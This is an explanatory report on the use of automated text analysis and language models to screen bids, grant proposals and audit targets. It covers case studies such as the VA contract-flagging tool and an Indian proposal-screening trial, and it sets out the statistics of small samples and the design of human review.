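# Automated text analysis in procurement, funding and audit decisions: why it should not decide alone, and how to design human review

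## What automated text analysis does in decisions about contracts, grants and audits

Automated text analysis is software that turns documents into labels, scores, extracted facts or summaries. It ranges from fixed keyword searches to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) explains that social scientists adopted it because collections of news articles and party manifestos were too large for people to label by hand. Public bodies and research funders have the same problem with bids, grant proposals, contracts and annual reports. Some now run these documents through software before an official reads them, or instead of having an official read them.

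Three invented examples show how automated text analysis is used in decisions about contracts, grants and audits. In procurement, a city council invites bids to clean its schools, and five firms reply. Software gives each bid points for every quality criterion its text appears to cover, and the council awards the contract to the firm with the highest total. In grant-making, a foundation opens a call for research on coastal flooding and receives 900 outlines, far more than its three programme officers can read in the month they have. Software labels each outline as in or out of scope, and the officers read only those in scope. In audit, a ministry pays 2,000 charities to run local services and can afford forty audits a year. Software searches the charities' annual reports for wording that resembles past cases of misuse, and the auditors visit the forty charities with the highest scores. In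 each case, the software assesses a whole organisation or a research idea from one document or a handful of documents.

### Three families of tool

The oldest tools match and count words. In the simplest version an official writes a list of terms and the software marks every document that contains them. A common refinement is term frequency–inverse document frequency (TF-IDF), which *Grappling with the Scale of Born-Digital Government Publications* (2021) describes as a measure of how prevalent a term is in one document relative to the whole collection. *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (2025) used it to compare the emphasis of two government strategy texts within a collection of 62. For a word that occurs f times in a document and appears in d of the N documents, the weight, before a final scaling, was:

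(1 + ln f) × (1 + ln((1 + N) / (1 + d)))

In a set of 62 documents, a word that occurs five times in one document scores about 9.8 if only three documents contain it and about 2.6 if all 62 do. The calculation does not account for meaning, so an outline on "inundation of shorelines" scores nothing for the term "coastal flooding".

To train a text classifier, people label a set of past documents. A program estimates which features of the text go with which label, then applies those patterns to new documents. In *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook that grew out of work with 13 research funders, Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues (2025) imagine a funding adviser built from thousands of applicants' CVs and funding histories. In their example, flight-related words and an engineering background come to predict success in aerospace funding. They warn that a model trained on past projects will probably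 work poorly for radically new ideas. In procurement, *A Cascaded Unsupervised-Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (2026) applies text classification to the noisy, unstructured comments on Ecuador's public tenders.

An official can use a prompted language model without supplying labelled examples. A developer has already trained the model on very large amounts of general text, and the official types an instruction in ordinary language, such as "Does this outline concern coastal flooding? Answer yes or no." This makes it easy to start, but the organisation controls neither the training data nor the design. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out that the organisation may also rely on the provider's general test results when it should test the model on its own task. Their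 example is New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

The families also differ in what an outsider can inspect. An auditor can read a keyword list or the weights in a simple statistical model, but can only feed test documents into a deep neural network and observe the results. A language model will produce a fluent explanation on request, but Rystrøm and colleagues note that the explanation is not guaranteed to reflect the basis of the answer.

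### From sorting documents to ending contracts

The same tool can do very different jobs. At its simplest, it organises text: it groups proposals by topic, finds near-duplicates or matches proposals to reviewers, as the Swiss National Science Foundation does. Mistakes here mostly waste time, though Newman-Griffis and colleagues caution that automated matching may favour reviewers from common disciplines and so shift who gets funded. A tool can also extract facts, such as a delivery date from a contract or the publications that a grant produced. A wrong date is easy to catch if someone checks it against the contract.

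The stakes are higher when the tool screens documents out, because nobody reads a rejected document later and could catch a mistake. Scoring requires a more substantive judgement, since the tool rates how good a proposal is rather than whether it meets the entry conditions, and in a close competition a few points decide who wins. The 'la Caixa' Foundation in Spain has tried this kind of scoring before peer review. If the software also drafts the rationale, the official no longer has to think the case through to justify the decision, and the written reasons, on which any appeal depends, may describe a judgement that nobody made.

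At the top of the scale, the output triggers an audit or the termination of a grant or contract. United States officials, for example, cancelled humanities grants with the help of a chatbot's labels. A terminated grantee loses money already promised, and perhaps the staff hired with it, while a rejected applicant loses a chance at funding. The ordering is rough, since any score becomes a screen once a cut-off is set, but it is a fair guide to how much checking a use deserves.

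Newman-Griffis and colleagues suggest that the division of labour between funder staff, who carry out administrative tasks, and peers, who assess content, might still mark the limit of legitimate AI use. The distinction is sensible, but screening for scope can involve both kinds of work. Whether a proposal fits a call looks like an administrative question, but answering it can require a good understanding of the science.

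### Counting the errors

A trial in India shows how much can go wrong at that step. In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) ran 959 proposals to a national programme through two tools and compared the results with the screening committee's decisions. The committee had sent 323 on to peer review and rejected 636. One tool matched each proposal's stated objectives against hand-curated keyword lists. (The study calls this its TF-IDF method, but it classified proposals by keyword matches and used TF-IDF weights for representation and exploration.) The other tool asked a language model to include or exclude each proposal based on its objectives.

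| | Keyword method | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Committee selected, tool kept | 255 | 148 |
| Committee selected, tool left out (false negative) | 68 | 175 |
| Committee rejected, tool kept (false positive) | 115 | 96 |
| Committee rejected, tool left out | 521 | 540 |
| Recall | 255 of 323 = 79% | 148 of 323 = 46% |
| Precision | 255 of 370 = 69% | 148 of 244 = 61% |

A false negative is a case that the tool misses but a competent full review would have selected. A false positive is a case that the tool selects but such a review would have left out. Recall is the share of the cases such a review would select that the tool also selects. Precision is the share of the tool's selections that are correct.

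The language model agreed with the committee on 72% of proposals, but a tool that rejected every proposal would have agreed on 66%. The model rejected more than half of the proposals that the committee wanted, which the overall accuracy figure does not show.

The result does not show that language models are worse than keywords in general. Nagarajappa and colleagues say they did not set out to benchmark models. They added fixed rules that excluded any proposal containing certain out-of-scope phrases, and those rules may have caused some of the losses. The committee's decisions are also only a stand-in for a competent full review. Researchers traditionally counted disagreement with human labels as machine error, which *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* calls reasonable for the time before large language models. But some of the 175 may be proposals the committee should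 have turned down.

Who bears the consequences of an error depends on what happens after selection. In proposal screening, a false negative ends an applicant's chances, while a false positive only takes up some of a reviewer's time. In audit selection, the false positive is the error that harms the organisation, because it puts an honest charity through an investigation, while a false negative leaves misuse undiscovered. When selection leads to termination, a false positive is the hardest error to repair. No single target for recall or precision can therefore suit all three decisions.

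### Signing and reviewing

A decision can rest solely on a machine's output in a formal or a factual sense. In the formal sense, the procedure provides for no other input and no person takes part. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported such a case in a cybersecurity call funded by UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency, where AI removed half of the applications before anyone had looked at them. After a backlash, the funder, CRANE, said it would reassess all of them, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

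In the factual sense, an official signs the decision, but the machine's output is still the only evidence that determines it, so the outcome for the applicant is the same as if nobody had signed. An official with 400 rejections to sign in four hours, for example, has 36 seconds for each, enough to read a title and a score. The official then answers for decisions that he or she had no real means of changing. Rystrøm and colleagues call this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the impact.

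Substantive review is review by someone with the evidence, time, competence and authority to reach a different result from the machine's. A panel of eminent scientists that sees only the shortlist cannot assess the proposals left off it. A junior clerk with the complete file may have no power to overturn a score. Even a reviewer who meets all four requirements may follow the machine against better evidence, a tendency known as automation bias.

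### Why institutions want these tools, and the claim to examine

The European Research Council, which funds basic research for the European Union, received 7,710 applications in its latest call for Starting Grants, 60% more than a year earlier, while the planned budget fell from €705 million to €594 million. ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies* gives these figures and notes that the Council had also widened eligibility, which must explain part of the rise. Mari Moora, a former member of one of the Council's evaluation panels, thinks AI-written applications are another major cause. She bases this on her impression of the prose, but if she is right, funders will want software to help them handle the extra applications.

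Staff shortages also matter. Nagarajappa and colleagues describe Indian programme officers who process large volumes under severe time limits and often fall back on informal rules of thumb. Automation does not always replace careful reading, because staff may not have been reading carefully before. A keyword rule also treats the same text the same way regardless of who wrote it or when it is processed. This consistency is an advantage over tired reviewers, but it also means that a mistake in the rule affects every applicant who uses the same wording.

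Automated analysis of a small number of documents should inform decisions about contracts, grants and audits, but it should not settle them. *The Payment Heterogeneity Index* (2026), which presents a related tool that scores suppliers on their payment records, states that suppliers with fewer than 50 records cannot be scored robustly. That threshold is for payment records and does not carry over to text, but one bid from a firm or three annual reports from a charity also give software very little to analyse.

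Liu and Sun (2023), in *From Voices to Validity*, studied text on that small scale, using 24 interviews about school policy in Washington State. GPT-4, then a leading language model, matched human coding 78% of the time on specific themes and 96% on broader ones. Awards tend to depend on the finer distinctions, where agreement was lower. Liu and Sun concluded that automated methods should supplement careful human analysis.

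Research on text analysis has paid little attention to what happens once an institution acts on the output, at least in one field with similar features, the analysis of students' written comments on teaching. These comments are often short and can affect someone's career. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (Eicher and da Silva, 2026), a scoping review, mapped 421 studies from 2015 to 2026 that applied text analysis to such comments, without pooling their results. Only 18 studies (4.3%) explicitly addressed the risk that institutions would use the output for promotion, performance evaluation, sanctions or ranking. Twelve dealt with promotion, five with sanctions and four with performance evaluation, with some overlap, and none dealt with ranking. Another six were unclear, and 397 did not address the risk. Yet 258 studies (61.3%) had at least demonstrated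 an output that somebody could act on.

The count of 18 studies is uncertain. Language models did much of the screening and data extraction, and when da Silva rechecked a sample that included all 18, the recheck confirmed only nine and found three others that the count had missed. Even if the count were doubled, more than nine in ten studies would still not mention the issue. That omission also doesn't prove that a university misuses the results.

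The screening for the review is also evidence against treating either machines or people as the standard. Two language models, working separately, both excluded four of the 38 studies that Eicher had judged eligible from the full text. But when Eicher and da Silva each sorted the same 51 records into keep or drop, they agreed on only 36. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A disagreement between a tool and a single human reader is, on its own, weak evidence about which of them is wrong.

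## How a document becomes a score, and where errors enter

Two people can sort the same records differently if what they are sorting for has not been precisely defined. The same problem affects software when the people setting it up leave the definition vague. Someone defines a concept, chooses which text the software will read, and writes the keywords or prompt. The software then extracts facts and produces a label or score, and someone decides which results lead to action. Each step has its own kind of error, and care at a later step does not undo an earlier mistake.

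Outsiders can follow these steps in a tool written for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in March 2025, because the investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the tool's code and the contracts it flagged. President Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran, on 17 March and wrote the tool the next day. It passed each contract to an older OpenAI language model twice, first to extract basic facts and then to label whether it was "munchable", Lavingia's word for a contract that VA could cancel. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

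### Defining the concept

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* describes the first step with two terms from measurement theory. The background concept is the loose cluster of meanings that people attach to a word such as "democracy" or "security". The systematized concept is the specific formulation that a researcher adopts for one study. A measure is valid if it tracks that formulation, and reliable if different people get the same result with it. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, anyone can count the word "flooding" in a proposal and get the same number, but that number may be a poor measure of whether the research concerns floods.

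A validity error occurs when a score measures something other than what the decision is about. VA wanted to find contracts it did not need, but Lavingia tested how far a service was from the patient. His prompt, which Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints with ProPublica's commentary, put direct patient care at level 0 and consultants whom VA could not replace with its own staff at level 1. He instructed the model to flag everything further from the patient, along with any service that VA employees could easily take over.

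A model that applied Lavingia's criteria perfectly would still have flagged contracts that VA needed. One criterion was distance from the patient, which is a poor measure of need. A hospital cannot work without an internet connection, even though the connection is several steps removed from the bedside. Brandon Roberts, one of the reporters, makes the same objection in GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, saying the test assumes that anyone who is not like a bedside nurse plays no direct part in care. Another criterion was whether VA staff could do the work. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies government use of AI, told ProPublica that outside firms can do many of the listed jobs more cheaply, and that taking them in-house could draw staff away from patients. Lavingia accepted that some jobs might be better left outside, since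 VA had a hiring freeze.

### Choosing the text

Lavingia's code gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. ProPublica puts this at about 2,500 words, but at a typical six characters per word, including spaces, it is closer to 1,700. The opening pages of a contract contain mostly summary information. If the evidence needed to settle the question comes later, the software makes a coverage error, no matter how well it processes the text it receives.

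Coverage errors can make a model miss contracts it should flag or flag contracts it should not. Lavingia instructed the model to flag contracts for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) work, but it flagged very few for that reason. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first pages of a contract are unlikely to mention such work. A contract for essential maintenance can look like office administration if it does not describe the equipment until page nine.

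Lavingia said he had to use an older model for which VA already had a contract, and according to a comment in his code, the text was cut to stay within that model's limits. Experts pointed out that OpenAI had models that accept more than fifty times as much text. A public body can therefore avoid this cut today, but it still has to choose which documents to use. A contract records what a supplier promised, but not how well the supplier performed or what would happen to a ward if the service stopped. In the Indian proposal-screening trial, Nagarajappa and colleagues worked mainly from each proposal's stated objectives, so a project whose policy relevance emerged only in its methods could look out of scope.

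### Writing the keywords or the prompt

Even with a sound concept and the full text, the instructions can be too vague or contradict each other, which is a specification error. Lavingia's prompt did not define "core medical/benefits" work, "necessary consultants" or DEI. He also asked the model to judge whether maintenance prices were reasonable, but gave it no prices for comparison. Waldo Jaquith, who once oversaw IT contracting at the Treasury Department, told ProPublica that people find this judgement hard too.

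Some of the rules also conflicted. The prompt protected the maintenance of critical medical equipment but listed "healthcare technology management" among the services to cancel. Hospitals use that phrase for looking after medical equipment. A contract to service scanners fits both rules, and the prompt gave no order of priority.

Keyword lists also have specification errors, usually because someone left out a synonym. Staff can trace an exclusion to the list and fix the list, but the effect of changing a prompt is hard to predict.

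*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tested how much clearer instructions help. Three doctoral students and 13 language models labelled 100 texts for whether they discussed an adversary's domestic politics. They then labelled the same texts again with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

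α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more closely with the people, with several reaching between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions, so a detailed prompt helps only if the model can follow it.

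### Extracting facts

In its first pass, the VA tool used a model to extract ten items, including the supplier's name and the total value of the contract. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica traced some of these extraction errors to outdated copies of contracts and others to the model picking an irrelevant number from the page. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected them.

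The correct values were in public databases, so the tool did not need a language model to find them. No one needed to read a contract to spot the error, since a simple count of repeated values would have shown 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, about $37 billion in total. In the published prompt, the second pass received the opening text of the contract again instead of the extracted facts, so a wrong value would not necessarily have changed the label. It could still mislead an official who used the list to look for the largest savings.

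The VA made errors of similar size without a language model. According to Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026), the department told Congress that one contract was worth more than $21 billion when its estimated total value was just over $74 million. A contracting official blamed a dashboard that miscalculated values, and another official blamed employees who did not know the terminology.

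### Producing the label

The software sometimes gives the wrong label even when the instruction is clear and the text is sufficient. Lavingia's prompt listed third-party financial audits and compliance reviews as exceptions not to be flagged, but the model still flagged many audit and compliance contracts as "soft services". In one case, the model's written explanation described the services as essential to accurate medical records and billing, then gave their administrative nature as the reason to cancel.

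Software is more likely to mislabel a document if it cannot record that it lacks the evidence. In the VA tool, the model could write "Not found" for a missing fact, but the published prompt offered no equivalent for the final label, since it reserved "N/A" for contract modifications. The model found none of the facts for one contract but still labelled it munchable, on the assumption that the work was administrative. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients and which its text describes as critical safety devices. With an "insufficient information" label, the tool could have flagged the contract for a person to check.

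### Setting the threshold

A threshold determines which scores lead to action. If it is set in the wrong place, even a good ranking can lead to bad decisions. When a ministry can afford only forty audits, its budget effectively sets the threshold, and the charity ranked forty-first may have almost the same score as the one ranked fortieth.

A yes-or-no answer from a language model also depends on a threshold, but nobody can see it, and it shifts with the wording of the prompt. For contracts without a fixed quantity, Lavingia told the model to "be more aggressive about termination" unless they were for core medical services or benefits processing. He also added clarifications based on past errors, and ProPublica found that all of them concerned contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia guessed that a colleague had found an earlier version not aggressive enough. An official can count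 how many more contracts a lower cut-off on a numerical score would catch, but can learn the effect of a phrase such as "more aggressive" only by running the tool with and without it and comparing the results.

### What became of the VA's flags

VA's press secretary told ProPublica that staff, including contracting experts and senior officials, review contracts several times before the department cancels or reduces any. Lavingia also said that nobody terminated a contract without human review. He described his part as giving VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top.

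ProPublica found that VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for cancer research. The overlap does not show that the flags caused those cancellations, because much of the cutting came earlier. According to a letter from two senators (Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, 2025), VA announced 585 cancellations on 3 March, two weeks before Lavingia started.

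The department's inspector general later reviewed the cancellations, and some of the findings reported by Military Times support VA. Contracting officials generally complied with acquisition rules, 86% of the 435 terminated contract actions involved consulting, and the number of proposed terminations fell as staff worked through them. But on 21 February VA officials had less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions, and on 25 February senior advisers and DOGE representatives directed them to terminate contracts although some reviews were incomplete. One contract terminated that day paid for audits of invoices for disability examinations, and VA reinstated it about six months later, so people could evidently make this kind of mistake without the tool.

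The senators had asked the inspector general to look at the use of AI and algorithms, but Military Times reports no finding on Lavingia's tool. It is still unknown how far the tool's flags influenced later cancellations. VA's reply plausibly describes the procedure, but it does not show that the reviewers had enough time or information to reject a flag.

### Strictness and missed proposals in the Indian trial

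In the Indian trial, the keyword method kept 370 proposals and the language model kept 244. The committee selected 323, so the language model's recall could not have exceeded 76%, even if every proposal it kept was correct. The keyword method's recall was 78.95%, so the language model kept too few proposals to match it. The language model also chose less accurately, which lowered its recall to 45.82%.

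Nagarajappa and colleagues give more weight to missed proposals than to unnecessary reviews, because peer reviewers never see a missed proposal and so cannot correct the mistake. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If one missed proposal is as bad as k unnecessary peer reviews, the total cost of a screen is:

cost = false positives + k × false negatives

| | False negatives | False positives | Cost if k = 1 | Cost if k = 5 | Cost if k = 10 |
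|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword method | 68 | 115 | 183 | 455 | 795 |
| Language model | 175 | 96 | 271 | 971 | 1,846 |
| No screen, all proposals reviewed | 0 | 636 | 636 | 636 | 636 |

The language model is better than the keyword method only if k is below about 0.18, which would mean that losing a good proposal matters less than a fifth as much as one unnecessary review. Few funders would accept that. If k is above about 7.7, sending every proposal to peer review is better than using either method. This calculation assumes that all missed proposals are equally valuable and that the funder could find enough reviewers, but it has the advantage that the funder must state how much a lost proposal matters.

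The tools also gave different results for 314 proposals, almost a third of the total. The keyword method kept 220 that the language model rejected, and the language model kept 94 that the keyword method rejected. A funder could send reviewers every proposal that either tool kept. In this case, reviewers would have received 464 proposals, and at most 68 of the committee's choices would have been left out, possibly far fewer.

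Nagarajappa and colleagues do not name the language model they used, so nobody can repeat the test or tell how old the model was. They also do not separate the proposals removed by their fixed exclusion rules from those the model rejected. They added those rules to make the filter conservative, so some of the 175 misses may reflect a deliberate choice of threshold. The trial provides no evidence that a current model with a detailed prompt and no such rules would perform as badly.

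The keyword method may look better than it is, because the paper describes no separate set of proposals for testing the hand-made lists. If the researchers adjusted the lists after looking at these 959 proposals, recall would probably be lower on the next call for proposals.

The benchmark is also limited because the committee judged whether proposals suited a programme that favoured policy-oriented over technology-oriented research, and did not assess scientific merit in depth. The paper at one point describes the selected proposals as "fundable", but they had only qualified for peer review. If the committee and the software both rejected a scientifically excellent proposal, the trial would count the rejection as correct.

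### How far labels change with the model and the prompt

A funder that tests one model with one prompt does not learn what another reasonable model or prompt would have produced. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how such choices affect research conclusions. It used 37 labelling tasks from social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

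The researchers then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and once with each set of machine labels, and counted an error when a difference appeared only with the machine labels, appeared only with the human labels, or changed direction between the two. The most capable models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about half. The risk of error ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology and the framing of issues.

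The 31% is directly relevant when an institution uses machine labels to compare groups, as when a council checks whether its software marks small firms' bids lower than large firms' bids. It is not the share of texts with a wrong label, and it does not predict how many bids a tool would wrongly reject.

Careful prompt writing did not remove the risk. Of the variation that the researchers' analysis explained, the type of task accounted for 21%, the model's performance for 8% and the prompt for less than 1%. Yet by choosing among the models and prompts in the study, a person could produce a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, and could reverse the direction of 68% of the real differences. No style of prompt is reliably safer on average, but a different model or wording can change a particular result. An official who revises a prompt until it flags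 the expected organisations could produce a false result without meaning to. The one-sided corrections to the VA prompt carried this risk.

Conclusions were most often wrong near the conventional cut-off for statistical significance, where error rates approached 70%. Bids close to an award threshold are similarly vulnerable because a small change in the score can reverse the outcome. When Baumann and colleagues used 100 human labels and no machine labels, they found false differences about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and machine labels without a statistical correction. However, the small human sample missed more real differences, so it suits a funder that mainly wants to avoid false positives.

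The study covers models from the generation of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and newer ones may do better. It also treats human labels as free of error. It excluded texts on which annotators disagreed, but in more than a dozen tasks each text had only one human label, so disagreement could not be detected. A funder cannot exclude ambiguous proposals this way.

### Human labels as an imperfect standard

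When a model and a person disagree, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or both answers may fit the text and the rules. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* examined the third possibility with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Three doctoral students and 13 models labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same written instructions. The students did not discuss difficult cases.

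Agreement among the three people varied widely by task. Alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02, slightly worse than chance, for emotive rhetoric. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the human average was 0.28 and those models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The newer models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

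People and models also had trouble with the same texts. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched the third student's label about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, and 66% of the time when they differed. For most models, small changes to the prompt also had more effect on the texts that divided the students. A label that changes with the prompt's wording may therefore be a sign that the case is hard to classify under the existing rules.

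This weakens the case for always preferring the human label, but it does not make human and model labels interchangeable. The students were not experts in all 14 subjects and had no training or practice round, so a trained team would probably have agreed more often. Agreement also measures reliability, not validity. For example, thirteen models and three officials could all agree that an internet contract is several layers removed from patient care, but VA would still need the internet connection.

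High overall agreement can also hide disagreement about the few cases that matter. When the students looked for commercial issues in a set of texts, pairs of students gave the same label 90% of the time on average, yet alpha was only 0.37. Fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, so they could agree on most texts by answering no. An audit tool that flags one charity in fifty has the same problem. With 100 texts and so few positives, one changed label can shift alpha a lot.

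## What a small number of documents can and cannot show

Even if a tool labels every document correctly, there may be too few documents to support a decision. An institution may have too few documents from one organisation, too few organisations to compare, or too few human-checked documents in the validation sample used to measure the tool's errors. Institutions often confuse these shortages, and fixing one does not fix the others. For example, a ministry whose staff check 1,000 reports from many charities will know fairly precisely how often its software is wrong, but it may still have only three reports from the charity it is thinking of auditing.

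### Few documents from one organisation

Suppose software flags three of a charity's eight reports, or 37.5%. A confidence interval shows how far the charity's underlying flag rate might be from that figure. If someone drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, works well for small samples. For a share p of n documents, its two ends are:

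(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The first charity has three flagged documents out of eight, so the calculation is (0.615 ± 0.413) ÷ 1.480, which gives roughly 14% to 69%. The second has 300 out of 800, which is the same share, but its interval is roughly 34% to 41%. If the ministry audits charities with a flag rate above 30%, it can be fairly confident that the second charity's true rate is above the cut-off. The first charity's true rate could be less than half the cut-off or more than twice as high.

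The formula in many textbooks, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is simpler but can be badly wrong for small samples. If the software flags none of the eight reports, this formula gives a range from 0% to 0%, as though the charity could never have a report flagged. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 32%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova compared such methods on simulated samples of 3 to 100 results in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). Even at 100, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which combines the data with a stated starting assumption.

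The software read all eight reports, so there is no sampling uncertainty about how many of them contain certain wording. But an audit decision depends on how the charity handles money, and the reports are only a sample of what its staff might have written about that. The interval also covers only the uncertainty that comes from the number of documents. If the flagged wording is a poor sign of misuse, even 300 flags out of 800 documents are poor evidence of it.

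The Wilson formula assumes that the documents are independent, meaning that, for a given underlying rate, a flag on one document does not make a flag on another more likely. Documents by one author are often not independent, because staff copy paragraphs from last year's report and a single late delivery can appear in three quarterly reports. If that delivery triggers the flag each time, the ministry counts one piece of evidence three times.

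A rough correction replaces the number of documents with an effective number. If the documents come in groups of m, and the correlation between labels within a group is ρ, then:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose two people each wrote four of the charity's eight reports, and ρ is 0.5. The reports then count as about three independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 8% to 81%. If the larger charity's 800 documents come from 20 projects with 40 documents each, the same correlation makes them equivalent to about 39 independent ones, and the interval becomes 24% to 53%. The ministry can no longer be confident that this charity is above the 30% cut-off either.

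Eight reports are too few to estimate the correlation, so the ministry would have to guess it or learn it from other charities. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped data and found that the Wilson interval contained the true rate less often than it should. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups was reliable at every sample size.

### Why small organisations fill both ends of a ranking

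Suppose the ministry's 2,000 charities all have a true flag rate of 10%. Half of them have five documents each and the other half have 100. A charity with five documents crosses a 30% cut-off if the software flags at least two, which happens about 8% of the time. A charity with 100 documents needs at least 30 flags, which has a chance of less than one in ten million. About 81 charities with five documents would therefore cross the cut-off, and almost certainly none with 100.

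All forty audits would go to small charities that are no worse than the rest. About nine of them would have three or more flags, and the ministry would have to pick the other 31 from about 73 charities tied at two out of five. About 590 small charities would have no flags, so a list of the cleanest charities would also contain only small ones.

Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, traces this pattern to a formula by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre:

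standard error of an average = standard deviation of the individual values ÷ √n

Halving the typical random error takes four times as many documents. Wainer's clearest example of how much small samples vary is kidney cancer in the United States. The counties with the lowest rates and those with the highest are both mostly rural, and often next door to each other, so the low rates are not evidence that country life is healthy. One death is enough to move a county of 100 people from the lowest group to the highest.

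Wainer and a colleague found the same pattern in the fifth-grade test scores of 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the 50 smallest (3%), when one or two would be expected if size made no difference. But nine of the 50 lowest-scoring schools were also among the 50 smallest, and overall there was no apparent relation between size and scores. Large foundations had paid to split big schools into smaller ones. Supporters of small schools had several arguments, including that so many of the best-performing schools were small.

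A government can also use such a ranking directly to award money. North Carolina gave awards to the schools whose results improved most over a year. Alex Tabarrok, an economist quoted on Andrew Gelman's blog (2005), reported that the smallest tenth of schools won the highest honours 27% of the time and the largest tenth about 1% of the time. The worst schools also came from the smallest tenth. A few unusually strong or weak pupils in the new intake can change a small school's average a lot.

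A single percentage cut-off can also be too lenient for large organisations. Wainer's oldest example is the trial of the pyx, an audit that has compared samples of English coins with a standard since 1150. The rules allowed 100 coins together to deviate by 1/400 of their weight, the same proportion as for one coin, although random errors largely cancel out across 100 coins. The allowance was ten times too wide by de Moivre's formula, so someone at the mint could pick out the heavy coins, melt them down and keep the extra gold. In the ministry's case, a charity with 100 documents and a true flag rate of 20% would cross the 30% cut-off only about 1% of the time, far less often than a charity with five documents and a true rate of 10%.

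### Few organisations to compare

When a council compares five bids, one of them will come first even if all five are equally good. If the software's scores contain random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of five points, the top bid would lead the runner-up by 3.3 points on average. The council could easily mistake that lead for a real difference in quality. Longer bids would help only if they made each score more accurate.

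With so few organisations, it is also hard to know what score is normal. A ministry with 2,000 charities can see whether a 30% flag rate is unusual, but a council with five bids has almost nothing to compare a score with. Some scores also depend on who else takes part. If two of the five bids contain a certain word, the part of the TF-IDF weight that reflects the word's rarity is 1.69. If the other firm that used the word withdraws, this rises to 1.92, although the remaining bid has not changed.

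A Bayesian calculation can at least show how uncertain a comparison is. Suppose the software flags three of one firm's eight documents and one of another firm's eight. If every underlying flag rate was equally plausible beforehand, there is about an 85% probability that the first firm has the higher rate. That may justify a closer look at the first firm's documents, but there is still about a one-in-seven chance that the second firm's rate is higher. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation assumes that the documents are independent.

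### Few human-checked documents

If officials check 30 randomly chosen labels and find no errors, the tool could still be wrong on nearly 10% of documents. A tool with a 10% error rate would pass all 30 checks about 4% of the time, and one with a 5% error rate about 21% of the time. As a rule of thumb, if officials find no errors in n checks, the true error rate could be as high as 3/n. To bring that limit down to 1%, they would need 300 checks without an error.

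The shortage is worse for recall, because only the cases that should be selected count towards it. A random sample of 30 of the 959 proposals in the Indian trial would include about ten that the committee selected. If a tool kept all ten, the Wilson interval for its recall would still start at 72%. In audit selection, the cases that should be selected can be much rarer. If one charity in fifty has misused money, more than half of all random samples of 30 charities would contain no misuse, and officials could not use those samples to measure how well the tool finds it.

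A small validation sample can also hide differences between groups. Suppose a tool mislabels 5% of large organisations' documents and 20% of small organisations' documents, and officials check 24 documents from large organisations and six from small ones. They would expect 1.2 errors in each group. If they find one error in each, the Wilson intervals are about 1% to 20% for large organisations and 3% to 56% for small ones, so the sample could not show that the error rates differ. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, officials would need to check about 75 documents from each group. A random sample seldom includes that many from a small group, so they would have to sample each group separately.

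### Correcting an average with human labels

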